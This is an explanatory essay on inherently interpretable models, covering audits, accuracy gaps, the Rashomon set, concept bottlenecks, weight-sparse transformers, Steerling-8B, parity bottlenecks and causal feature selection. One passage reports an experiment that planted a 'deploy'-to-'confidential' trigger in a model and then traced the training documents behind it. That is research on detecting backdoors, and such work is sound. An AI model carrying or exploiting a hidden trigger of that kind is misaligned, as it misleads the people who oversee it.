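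These studies probably understate what a good audit can achieve, because the participants had about an hour with unfamiliar data, whereas the IBM team knew its own company's contracts and could take its time. But nobody knows how many faults the IBM team missed. The published successes describe only the faults that people found, so they can't be used to estimate a detection rate.

Simpler graphs might help people find faults. *BAM* (2026) argues that elaborate curves, even accurate ones, are too hard to check against expert knowledge to suit a model that people have to audit. It restricts every term to a simple formula in two features. Most tests of such designs measure whether people can read the graphs. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), for example, 25 people correctly answered 83.2 per cent of the warm-up questions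 about one design. But the apartment experiments showed that people can understand a model well and still miss its mistakes.

### Whether explanations of opaque models do better

Developers could still find faults in black-box models if post hoc explanations reliably revealed hidden patterns. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by training neural networks on images with a planted pattern. In one dataset, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so that the network could use the tag to estimate bone age. In other tests, the pattern was stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the pattern, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes, and checked that more than 85 per cent switched to the class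 associated with the pattern.

They then applied three kinds of explanation: heat maps of the pixels that influenced the prediction, scores for how much the network used a concept the user chose, and lists of influential training examples. The heat maps usually highlighted the tag when the image contained one. But a developer who does not know about the tag may look only at images without it, and for those the explanations did not clearly distinguish a faulty network from a sound one. The heat maps also highlighted the tag even for networks that ignored it. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew to look for it.

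Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they would recommend a network that identified dog breeds. About half of them had trained a model before. The median rating for a faulty network was 4 without an explanation. It was 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation when the researchers had not mentioned spurious patterns, so the explanations raised some doubt but did not lead people to reject the network. The median fell to 2 only among people whom the researchers had warned about such patterns and who could see the concept scores.

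Other researchers are more optimistic. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to compare explanations and concludes that some may reveal unknown spurious correlations. Delzer and Bender note that audits based on explanations have repeatedly uncovered unexpected failures in accurate models. Automated searches can also flag unusual behaviour for a person to examine. But according to *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), an expert often has to decide whether the behaviour is a fault, because unusual reasoning can be medically valid. Auditing a readable model requires the same judgement.

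### How to measure the accuracy gap

The accuracy gap is the accuracy that a developer gives up by insisting on a readable model:

$$g=\text{Acc}(h_{any})-\text{Acc}(h_{read})$$

Here $h_{any}$ is the most accurate model of any kind and $h_{read}$ is the most accurate readable one. Both accuracies come from a test set. For models that predict a number, researchers often compare $R^2$, the share of the variation in the outcome that the model explains, instead of accuracy. In practice the gap depends on which models the developer has tried, and it can be negative. In the study by Kaur and colleagues, the additive model was right in 90.7 per cent of test cases and the boosted trees in 90.4.

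Small gaps in accuracy between models are hard to measure. Suppose we test two models on the same 1,000 cases, and in 100 of them one model is right and the other is wrong. The standard error of the gap is then about $\sqrt{100}/1000$, or one percentage point, so a gap of one point could easily be due to chance. This is one reason to compare models on many datasets.

### Readable models against the best alternatives

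On tabular data, additive models with pairwise terms are nearly as accurate as the best black boxes. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested a new model of this type on 300 datasets. It ranked 11th of 29 methods at predicting numbers and 7th of 32 at both binary and multiclass classification. These ranks don't show how large the gaps were, but the model did slightly better on average than a standard neural network, and the researchers describe its performance as comparable to that of leading methods such as boosted trees. They did not tune its settings, so it might do better with tuning. They also cite an earlier comparison on 20 datasets, in which seven kinds of additive model were competitive with five kinds of black box.

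The new model is much harder to read than the pneumonia model built by Caruana and colleagues. The pneumonia model had ten heat maps, but the new one includes every pair of features, so it would have 1,035 on the same data. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that leaving out the pairs reduced accuracy, so a benchmark result for an "interpretable" model may not apply to a version that someone could audit in an afternoon.

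A developer who tries only one readable method may also overestimate the accuracy gap. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 such methods on 216 datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. Explainable Boosting Machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, did best at predicting numbers. No method led consistently at classification, and a dataset's properties gave little indication of which method would do best.

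Interpretable models now face stronger competition from tabular foundation models. These neural networks are pretrained on many tables and can then make predictions for a new one without further training. *TabTune* (2025) reports that they are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees, averaging 85 to 88 per cent compared with 83 to 86. *Light-Weight Benchmarks Reveal the Hidden Hardware Cost of Zero-Shot Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) found smaller gains across four datasets, typically under one point, and on one of them a foundation model was 1.7 points less accurate than boosted trees.

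If a readable model matches boosted trees, these figures suggest that it trails a foundation model by 0 to 4 points. This estimate is rough because the comparisons used different datasets. A loss of 4 points would be serious, because at the accuracies in *TabTune* the readable model would make about a third more mistakes than the foundation model.

### The Rashomon set and the case for a simple model

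Rudin's conjecture that accurate readable models are common rests on the Rashomon set. Formally, the set contains every model whose loss is within a small margin $\epsilon$ of the best:

$$\mathcal{S}_\epsilon=\Big\{h\in\mathcal{F}:\;R^{emp}(h)\le\min_{h'\in\mathcal{F}}R^{emp}(h')+\epsilon\Big\}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models under consideration. If the best model misclassifies 10 per cent of cases and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the set contains every model that misclassifies at most 11 per cent. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of $\mathcal{F}$ in the set.

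*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) sets out the argument that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Noise in the outcomes makes many models almost as accurate as the best one.
2. When there are many good models, the set is likely to contain a whole neighbourhood of similar functions, instead of a few isolated ones.
3. Simple functions can approximate complicated ones. If the neighbourhood is large enough, at least one simple function lies inside it, and that function is also in the Rashomon set.

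Noise can enlarge the set by shrinking the differences in error between models. Suppose that chance flips a fraction $\rho$ of the labels in a yes-or-no problem. A model with an error rate of $e$ without noise then has an error rate of $\rho+(1-2\rho)e$. With $\rho=0.3$, a perfect model has an error of 30 per cent, and a model with $e=0.05$ has an error of 32 per cent. The noise has reduced the difference from 5 points to 2, so both models now fall within a margin of 2 points. Predictions of arrest or illness involve this kind of noise, because people with identical records can have different outcomes.

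Some evidence supports the argument. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) computed Rashomon ratios for decision trees and linear models on 19 datasets, and found that good models made up a larger share of the simpler classes. However, *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) acknowledges that cases with an extremely small Rashomon set are easy to construct. For instance, if the label depends on whether an odd number of 20 random switches are on, a model that ignores even one switch does no better than guessing. Developers can't easily check in advance whether they face such a case. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) describes the true Rashomon set, which is defined by expected loss instead of training loss, as practically unmeasurable.

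The argument also relies on a mathematical sense of "simple", in which a polynomial of lower degree is simpler. A low-degree polynomial in the pixels of an X-ray is simple in that sense, but no radiologist could understand it.

A simple, readable model may still rely on a pattern that will fail. Ranking pneumonia patients by hospital alone worked well on Zech and colleagues' pooled data, but would be useless at a new hospital. Anyone who read the rule, however, would see the problem at once.

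### Choosing when the deployment data are unknown

When a readable model is almost as accurate as a less readable one on the test data, choosing it loses little accuracy if conditions stay the same. Because of spurious correlations and underspecification, either model could do better if conditions change.

Dimitriadis and colleagues provide some evidence that additive models cope better with unfamiliar cases. They chose a region of the data that was hard to predict, left it out of training, and tested their additive model and boosted trees on it. The additive model's $R^2$ fell by less than that of the boosted trees on 18 of 22 datasets. The average advantage was 0.25, but two datasets contributed much of it, and the median was 0.12. The advantage probably arises because the model's smooth curves extend sensibly into gaps in the data, which would happen whether or not anyone inspected them.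 The experiment left the relation between features and outcome unchanged, so it did not test how the models handle spurious correlations.

For spurious correlations, the benefit of a readable model depends on the audit. Suppose that both models have learned the same pattern, that it will fail in use with probability $p$, and that its failure would lower accuracy by $L$. Auditors find the pattern in the readable model and remove it with probability $r$, but nobody finds it in the black box. The readable model then has the higher expected accuracy in use if

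$$p\,r\,L>g$$

If the gap is 1 point, the potential loss is 10 points and the detection rate is the 4 in 11 found for the false ages, $p$ has to exceed about 28 per cent. Three auditors working independently would find the fault about 74 per cent of the time, which would lower the threshold to about 13 per cent. In practice they would probably share some blind spots, and the data scientists in that study were helped by a question about age.

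The designer can measure $g$ on the test data but has to judge $p$ and $L$, so the formula can't settle the choice by itself. When $g$ is close to zero, even a modest chance of a serious hidden fault favours the readable model, provided that people who know the subject will audit it. If nobody will, $r$ is zero, and giving up accuracy provides no protection against a spurious pattern.

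## Neural networks and language models built to be interpretable

Rule lists, scoring systems and additive models work on tables, in which each column already means something to a person. Images and text have no such columns. An additive model for chest X-rays of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels would have a million curves, each showing how the brightness of one pixel affects the predicted risk of pneumonia. No radiologist could judge such a curve, and its meaning would change if the patient stood a little to the left. Words are easier to read than pixels, but their effect depends on the words around them, as in "no sign of pneumonia".

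A neural network combines pixels or words into its own features over many layers, and people usually can't interpret these features. Several groups have therefore redesigned networks so that some internal features correspond to ideas a person can name.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck is a layer that routes a network's prediction through named concepts. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe it as two functions in sequence:

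$$x\xrightarrow{\;\phi\;}c\xrightarrow{\;\psi\;}y$$

For a chest X-ray $x$, $\phi$ might produce concept values $c$ between 0 and 1 for cloudy patches and fluid around the lungs, and $\psi$ would turn those values into a prediction $y$. In the original design $\psi$ is linear, so a reader can see how much each concept adds to the prediction.

Training requires labels for the concepts as well as for the outcome, and it minimises two losses together:

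$$L_{pred}\big(\psi(\phi(x)),y\big)+\lambda\,L_{concept}\big(\phi(x),c\big)$$

The prediction loss penalises wrong diagnoses, the concept loss penalises concept values that don't match the labels, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

A person can correct a concept's value while the model is in use. Suppose the log odds of pneumonia are $-3+4c_1+c_2$, where $c_1$ stands for cloudy patches and $c_2$ for fluid. With $c_1=0.9$ and $c_2=0.2$, the predicted risk is 69 per cent. A radiologist who sees that the "patches" are folds in the patient's gown can set $c_1$ to 0, and the predicted risk drops to 6 per cent. This changes only one prediction, but an engineer can remove a concept from all predictions by setting its weight in $\psi$ to zero.

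The concept values may contain information beyond the concepts they are named after, a problem called leakage. Suppose the network gives cloudy patches a value of 0.95 on X-rays from Mount Sinai and 0.75 on those from the NIH. A radiologist would read both as "present", but if the concept has a weight of 4, the difference multiplies the predicted odds of pneumonia by 2.2 purely because of the hospital. Training to reduce the prediction loss favours such differences, since any information about the hospital improves predictions on the training data.

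Koh and colleagues dealt with leakage by training the two functions separately. If $\psi$ learns from the true concept labels, which are all 0 or 1, it never learns to exploit the difference between 0.75 and 0.95. But it also can't use information outside the concept list. A later design, the concept bottleneck generative model, adds a channel of unnamed features to carry the missing information. This improves accuracy if the concept list was incomplete, but part of the prediction then depends on features a person can't interpret.

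Even without leakage, only the second half of a concept bottleneck is interpretable in the strict sense that the rule people read is the rule that produces the prediction. The first half is an ordinary neural network. It may have detected "cloudy patches" partly from the metal token on the X-ray, and the concept value would not show this.

The two properties of these designs that matter most for safety are how much of the prediction passes through parts that a person can name and whether removing a concept guarantees that it no longer affects the prediction. Three recent attempts to build interpretable language models differ widely on these properties.

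### Weight-sparse transformers

Most language models are transformers, neural networks that predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly all the weights connecting its parts are nonzero. Researchers suspect that such networks use superposition, representing more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts.

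A team at OpenAI tried to discourage it by leaving each neuron only a few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They began with dense matrices and gradually lowered the number of nonzero weights allowed, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

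The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task they looked for a circuit, the smallest part of the model that can do the task alone. They gave every node (a neuron, or a channel through which layers exchange information) an on-off switch. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training data. An optimiser then searched for switch settings that kept the model's loss on the task low with as few nodes on as possible.

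One task is to close a string of text in Python, which must end with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works as follows:

1. An early layer computes two numbers for each token. One is positive for any opening quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head, a component that copies information from earlier tokens, uses the first number to locate the opening mark and copies the second number to the current position.
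3. If the copied number is positive the model predicts a double mark, and if it is negative a single one.

A task's circuit still did the task almost perfectly with every other node frozen, but performance collapsed when the circuit was removed and the rest of the model was left intact.

Another circuit used a faulty rule to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averaged an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text instead of counting the open brackets. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. They also made the model close too many by putting unmatched brackets in a comment. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. Like the asthma rule, the averaging rule worked on typical data, and people found its weakness by reading the model.

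The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on the training distribution. At a fixed model size, increasing sparsity simplified the circuits but made the model worse at predicting code. Larger models with the same number of nonzero weights had simpler circuits and predicted code better.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of comparable ability, partly because AI chips are designed to multiply dense matrices. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect anyone to train a leading model this way. In a post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao describes having to train new models as a downside that the team accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean.

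The team hopes instead to use sparse models to study dense ones. In an early test, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal states. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark from double to single and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to predict a single mark. But this makes the sparse model a post hoc explanation of the dense one, with the weaknesses of such explanations.

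*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits do not reflect the model's true computations. The method of finding circuits gives some reason for concern, because it searches for any small set of nodes that can do the task while the others are frozen, and the full model may do the task differently. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test.

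### Whether single weights can be explained

A circuit describes a model's behaviour on one task, but its weights may do something else on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (July 2026) tested whether a short description could cover everything a weight is used for. They examined OpenAI's sparse model, a sparse and a dense model that Drori trained on simple stories, and the older dense model Pythia-70m.

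The researchers set each weight in their sample to zero in turn and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions, each a short program that marks where the weight should matter. For one weight in OpenAI's model, the best program marked the Python keywords "import" and "from".

To score a description $f$, the researchers restored the weight only where $f$ applied and measured how much of the damage this undid:

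$$\text{recovery}(f)=1-\frac{L_f-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0}$$

Here $L_0$ is the loss of the intact model, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ the loss with the weight restored only where $f$ applies. If removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410, and restoring it where $f$ applies lowers the loss to 2.3401, the recovery is 90 per cent. For a good description, restoring the weight where the description applied had to recover at least 75 per cent, and restoring it everywhere else could recover at most 25 per cent. The description also had to apply to no more than half the text, because one that applied everywhere would pass the other two tests without explaining anything.

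| Model | Passed on the text used to write the description | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effect on the loss passed. Changing the language model that wrote the descriptions changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

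This is good evidence that sparsity helps, and it comes from researchers who did not build the models. But even in the best model, 85 per cent of the nonzero weights failed the strict test. Some of them may have a meaning that these simple programs can't express, such as whether a phrase refers to a person. And a successful description identifies only where a weight matters, not what it does there.

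Weight-sparse models therefore pass the naming test on a few simple tasks but not as whole models. Removing a concept is also reliable only on such tasks. Deleting the circuit for quotation marks stops the model from closing strings correctly, but Gao and colleagues found that in more complex tasks a concept is often spread over several nodes that also have other functions. Deleting the most obvious node could therefore leave part of the concept in place and damage something unrelated.

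### Steerling-8B

In August 2026, the company Guide Labs presented Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and a concept layer just before its output. One of its creators, Julius Adebayo, led the earlier study showing that post hoc explanations often miss unknown spurious patterns. Guide Labs both built and evaluated the model.

The concept layer splits the network's internal state $h$, a long list of numbers, into three parts:

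$$h=\hat{k}+\hat{u}+\varepsilon,\qquad \hat{k}=\sum_i k_iK_i$$

Each named concept $i$ has a vector $K_i$, and its activation $k_i$, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly it is present. The unnamed part $\hat{u}$ is a similar sum over features that the model learned without labels. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. Because the last step of the model is linear, the score of any possible next token $y$ splits in the same way:

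$$\text{score}(y)=W_y\cdot\hat{k}\;+\;W_y\cdot\hat{u}\;+\;W_y\cdot\varepsilon$$

where $W_y$ is the list of output weights for that token, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If a token has a score of 6, for example, named concepts might contribute 2.5, unnamed features 3 and the residual 0.5. The 2.5 splits further into a contribution from each concept. In the later stages of training, Guide Labs limited each token to 32 active named concepts and 128 active unnamed features, which makes the list short enough to inspect.

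The model has 33,732 named concepts, too many to define by hand. Guide Labs had a language model tag 44 million short passages, which produced 14 million different tags. Software grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded the incoherent ones. A language model named the remaining clusters, and a final step merged near-duplicates. A smaller model then used the resulting concepts to label the whole training corpus. Most of the concepts are topics, but about 80 describe tone, 38 refer to demographic groups and 8 concern alignment.

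Steerling-8B's training adds two losses to those of an ordinary concept bottleneck. One trains the unnamed features to reproduce what the named concepts leave out, which shrinks the residual. The other penalises correlation between the named and unnamed parts, so that they don't carry the same information. To reduce leakage, Guide Labs at first replaced the model's own concept activations with the true labels, as Koh and colleagues had. But the labels are not available when people use the model, so the company gradually phased this out. It still used the labels half the time at the end of the main training, and stopped completely only in a shorter second stage. With only the model's own activations in use, training again favoured putting extra information into them.

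### What the concept layer costs

The concept layer makes up about 4 per cent of Steerling-8B's parameters. This share falls as models grow because the number of concepts stays fixed. Madsen and colleagues calculate that it would be below 1 per cent in the largest models.

Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without the concept layer, across three orders of magnitude of computation, to find out whether it makes models less capable. They found that it does, but only by a small amount that stays constant with scale. All four of their measures of interpretability improved as the models grew, including the accuracy of the concept activations and the share of the output that did not depend on the residual. The smallest models are a poor basis for comparison, however, because the concept layer accounts for most of their parameters (89 per cent in a model of 10 million). The team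 used the small models to predict a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72.

They also compared the finished model with open models of similar size released between 2023 and early 2025. The table gives each model's average score on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, taken before any training to follow instructions.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2% |
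| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% |

Steerling-8B scored about 6 points below the average of the others, which used between 2 and 16 times as much computation. After training to follow instructions, it scored about 12 points below the average of five of them on a different set of tests. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the concept layer, since the models also differ in their training data and computation. Steerling-8B is weak in mathematics and code at least partly because its initial training data contained little of either. A badly chosen training schedule also damaged its general knowledge, but further training restored it.

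### Whether the named concepts mean what they appear to mean

Guide Labs tested the concept names on people. Nine annotators saw word lists for 100 concepts and tried to name what the words in each list had in common. Each list contained words that were unusually common in passages with the concept. The annotators found a recognisable idea 55 per cent of the time, a borderline one 27 per cent and none 17 per cent. Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing where each name came from. The names in the library averaged 3.98, names written by other annotators 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts 2.72 or less.

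So the language model's names are at least as good as human ones. But the study tested whether the names fit passages of text, not whether they fit what Steerling-8B does with the concepts. To test that, Madsen and colleagues asked a language model to rate how well each concept's name matches the tokens that the concept makes more likely, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5. A concept could do well on both tests and still leak, as in their example of a concept called "sports" that also contains information about gender.

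The company's main figure for how much of the output passes through the concept layer is 0.876. This is the combined size of the named and unnamed contributions divided by the combined size of all three. In the example above, it would be $(2.5+3)/6\approx0.92$, although named concepts contributed less than half of the score. The named concepts could therefore have a large or a small role in a model that scores 0.876. By this measure, about an eighth of the output came from the residual. Guide Labs tried leaving the residual out, which would have made the figure 1, but kept it because the model was noticeably less capable without it.

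Keeping the residual makes removal much less certain. The residual is whatever the other two parts leave out, so the three always add up to the original $h$. If an engineer sets the activation of "sports" to zero and the model then recomputes the residual, the residual takes up exactly what the engineer removed, and the output doesn't change. To remove the direct contribution of "sports", the engineer has to hold the residual fixed. The size of that contribution is known in advance, which is an advantage over an ordinary language model.

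Deleting the sports concept still doesn't guarantee that sports no longer influence the output. Closely related concepts, the unnamed features and the residual can all carry some of the same information. The penalty on correlation discourages this for the unnamed features but doesn't prevent it. The concept layer also comes last, so earlier layers may already have used the information to compute the rest of $h$. If a model judged job applicants partly by their gender, deleting the gender concept at the end wouldn't undo a judgement made in earlier layers. Madsen and colleagues accept this limit. They define inherent interpretability as a guarantee about particular questions, such as how much a concept contributed to a score, and do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

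Tests of steering, which changes the output by acting on a concept directly, also suggest that control is incomplete. Madsen and colleagues added concepts to the model's internal state and had a language model rate the resulting text from 0 to 2. The text averaged 1.25 for how clearly the concept appeared and 1.06 for writing quality. The combined score was 1.15, about the same as an earlier version of the model achieved when the researchers described the concept in the prompt instead.

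### Parity bottleneck layers

Most of a network remains unreadable if its only concept layer is at the end. An alternative is to put a bottleneck in every layer. Researchers usually look for readable features inside a network by using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, trained post hoc to express the first one's internal states as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. The features it finds are often of little use. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) examined the 65,536 features of one such dictionary for an image model. Only 19 per cent were above average both in how well they matched a nameable concept and in how well they could control the output. The dictionary also lacked 27 to 45 per cent of the concepts on two lists related to its training images.

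Building the dictionary into the network would ensure that the network uses the features, but storing and searching a large dictionary in every layer takes a great deal of memory and computation. Mack, Tou and colleagues (July 2026) proposed a less demanding method in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*. Mack works at the research organisation Principles of Intelligence, and the team evaluated its own models.

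Their dictionary is a fixed mathematical pattern, so the network doesn't have to learn or store it. Each feature has a binary number and a direction, which is a list of plus and minus signs. To find each sign, the computer counts the ones among certain digits of the number. An even count gives plus and an odd count gives minus. Feature 5, for example, is 101 in binary. A sign based on the first and last digits is plus because both are ones, while a sign based on only the first digit is minus because the count is one. Mack and colleagues chose which digits to check so that any two directions are nearly at right angles, which limits interference between features.

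In each layer, the network scores a limited set of features, then scores only the features linked to the highest-scoring ones, and repeats this step. It keeps a few features and rebuilds its internal state from them. The rebuilt state goes into the layer's MLP, the block that processes each token separately. Unlike Steerling-8B's concept layer, this bottleneck has no residual, so the MLP receives only information from the chosen features.

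Mack and colleagues trained models with about 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The larger one needed 20 billion tokens to reach the loss that a dense model reached with 3 billion, and each token took longer to process. They estimate that training at this size takes 8 to 14 times as much compute as training a dense model of similar ability. This is far more than Guide Labs reports for its concept layer but far less than sparse weights require.

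The built-in features were compared with features from sparse autoencoders trained on dense models of similar ability. In three tasks, such as choosing the right pronoun for a name, changing the model's answer required editing fewer built-in features than autoencoder features. Steering with the built-in features produced clearer concepts (a peak score of 0.23 against 0.18) and damaged fluency less. The built-in features were also slightly better at detecting known concepts, but they were harder for a language model to describe.

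In a test closer to the problem of bad training data, the researchers taught a model to follow the word "deploy" with "confidential", then used its features to search 12,900 documents for the ones that had caused this behavior. The features did about as well as an autoencoder's, but most of the documents they retrieved had not caused it.

Parity bottlenecks give a stronger guarantee than Steerling-8B in one respect. If an engineer blocks a feature in a layer's bottleneck, that layer's MLP can't receive it by another route within the layer. But the attention heads don't read from the bottleneck, so they can still pass the same information between tokens and on to later layers. Mack and colleagues also tried a bottleneck for the attention heads, but the features were harder to interpret. A concept may also be split across several features, so blocking one may not block the concept. The features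 also have no names until someone examines them after training.

### The distance from leading models

All three designs are far behind the leading models of late 2026. The weight-sparse models write only short pieces of Python, and Gao and colleagues mention the level of GPT-3 (2020) as a goal for future work. Mack and colleagues describe their models as on the scale of GPT-2 (2019). On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four endings to a passage, their larger model scored 38.5 per cent and Steerling-8B scored 70.3 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent.

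Steerling-8B is the most capable of the three but is roughly comparable to small open models from 2023. It solved 8.5 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, whereas the leading models now complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. The difference in size is harder to state because the leading models' developers rarely publish parameter counts.

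Cost is the main obstacle to using sparse weights or parity bottlenecks. A developer who spends $1 billion training a model would need at least $8 billion to train a parity version, if the ratio measured at 1.3 billion parameters held at that scale, and at least $100 billion to train a weight-sparse version. A concept layer like Steerling-8B's would add little to the cost, but the developer would still not know how much of the model's behaviour depended on the named concepts.

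## Causal variable selection and the argument for it

Varshney and Alemzadeh's other approach to inherently safe design is to exclude variables that have no causal relation to the outcome. The developer does this before training, so it doesn't depend on anyone reading the finished model. The idea is that a causal relation persists when conditions change, whereas other associations may disappear.

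### Causal graphs and structural equations

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. For IBM's project on resignations, part of the graph might look like this:

$$\text{acquired company}\;\to\;\text{contract in force}\;\to\;\text{resignation}$$

A variable's causal parents are the variables with arrows into it. Here the contract is a parent of resignation, and the company is only an indirect cause. When the contracts ran out, the link between company and contract changed, but people still bound by a contract were as unlikely to leave as before. On this simplified graph, a model that used the contract would have stayed accurate, while one that used the company would have failed. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, likewise warn that indirect causes may not be enough for stable predictions.

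Structural equations turn the arrows into mathematics. Each variable is a function of its parents and a noise term that stands for everything else:

$$X_j=f_j(\text{parents of }X_j,\;N_j)$$

The graph must have no loops, and the noise terms must be independent. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, describe an intervention as replacing one equation while the others stay the same. The change can affect variables further along the arrows but never the parents of the changed variable. For instance, if a hospital buys new scanners, its X-rays will look different, but the same patients will have pneumonia.

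### Four sets of features

"Causal features" can mean several things, and the argument for safety doesn't apply to all of them. A small graph of skin cancer, adapted from *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026), shows the differences. Inherited risk and sun exposure cause the cancer, which changes the colour and texture of a mole. The recorded colour also depends on the camera. People who spend more time in the sun own more sunglasses, which have no effect on cancer.

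| Set | Definition | Members in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal parents | Variables that directly affect the outcome | Inherited risk, sun exposure |
| Invariant set | Features that, taken together, have the same relation to the outcome in every environment considered | The parents alone, or the parents and texture, if only the way colour is recorded changes |
| Markov blanket | The smallest set that contains everything the features can reveal about the outcome | The parents, colour, texture and camera |
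| Correlated features | Features associated with the outcome for any reason | The parents, colour, texture and sunglasses |

The Markov blanket consists of the outcome's parents, its effects, and the other parents of those effects. It includes the camera, even though the camera has no association with cancer, because knowing the camera helps a model interpret the colour. Sunglasses aren't in the blanket, because they add no information once sun exposure is known.

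In a single environment, no set of features predicts better than the Markov blanket. But if a new hospital's software alters the image colours, a model that uses the whole blanket may fail. Invariance depends on the environments considered and is a property of a set of features taken together, so a problem can have several invariant sets.

Researchers sometimes confuse these sets. In *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning*, Moraffah, Sheth and colleagues (2024) describe causal feature selection as a search for features that influence the outcome, but then define it as finding the Markov blanket, which includes symptoms. Varshney and Alemzadeh's wording, features "causally related to the outcome", would also include symptoms. Their argument from changing conditions holds for the parents and for other invariant sets, but not for the Markov blanket in general.

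### The worst-case theorem

The mathematical case for causal parents is a theorem about the worst case. Suppose that

$$Y=g(X_{PA})+\varepsilon$$

where $X_{PA}$ are the parents of $Y$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and is independent of them. Among all prediction rules, the causal rule $g(X_{PA})$ then minimises the highest expected squared error over all interventions on the features. In the terms of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), the uncertainty set contains every distribution that such an intervention could produce.

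The proof is short:

1. The causal rule's error is $\varepsilon$ whatever happens to the features, so its expected squared error is always $\text{Var}(\varepsilon)$.
2. One possible intervention sets every feature to a value unrelated to $\varepsilon$. Under it, any other rule $f$ has an expected squared error of $\mathbb{E}[(g(X_{PA})-f(X))^2]+\text{Var}(\varepsilon)$, which is at least $\text{Var}(\varepsilon)$.
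3. So no rule can have a worst case below that of the causal rule.

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt question whether real problems meet the four assumptions behind such results, though they do not dispute the results.

**The data include all the parents.** The intensive care that protected pneumonia patients with asthma directly affects survival, but a model that helps decide on admission can't use that care as a feature because it begins after the prediction. Asthma itself affects survival, both through the lungs and through the care it prompts, so a developer who selected causes would probably have kept it, and causal selection would not have removed the asthma rule.

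The argument for causal variables assumes that the mechanism producing the outcome stays the same. If the labelling standard changes, as it did between Mount Sinai and the other hospitals, even a model built on the true causes of pneumonia will predict the labels incorrectly.

**The argument assumes that no hidden confounder affects both the features and the outcome.** If one does, the noise is correlated with the parents, and ordinary regression on the parents no longer recovers the causal rule. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) shows that the causal rule can still perform best in the worst case, for example if every intervention considered breaks the link between the features and the confounder. The developer would then need a method other than ordinary regression to learn the rule.

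**Large interventions are possible.** Step 2 of the proof uses an intervention that cuts the link between a symptom and the disease altogether. If that can't happen, a rule that uses the symptom may be better even in the worst case.

We can't tell from training data whether the assumptions will hold in use. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues can test whether a set of features is invariant across the training environments, but they must assume it will also be invariant in the new one. They believe that nothing useful can be proved about an unseen environment without an assumption like this.

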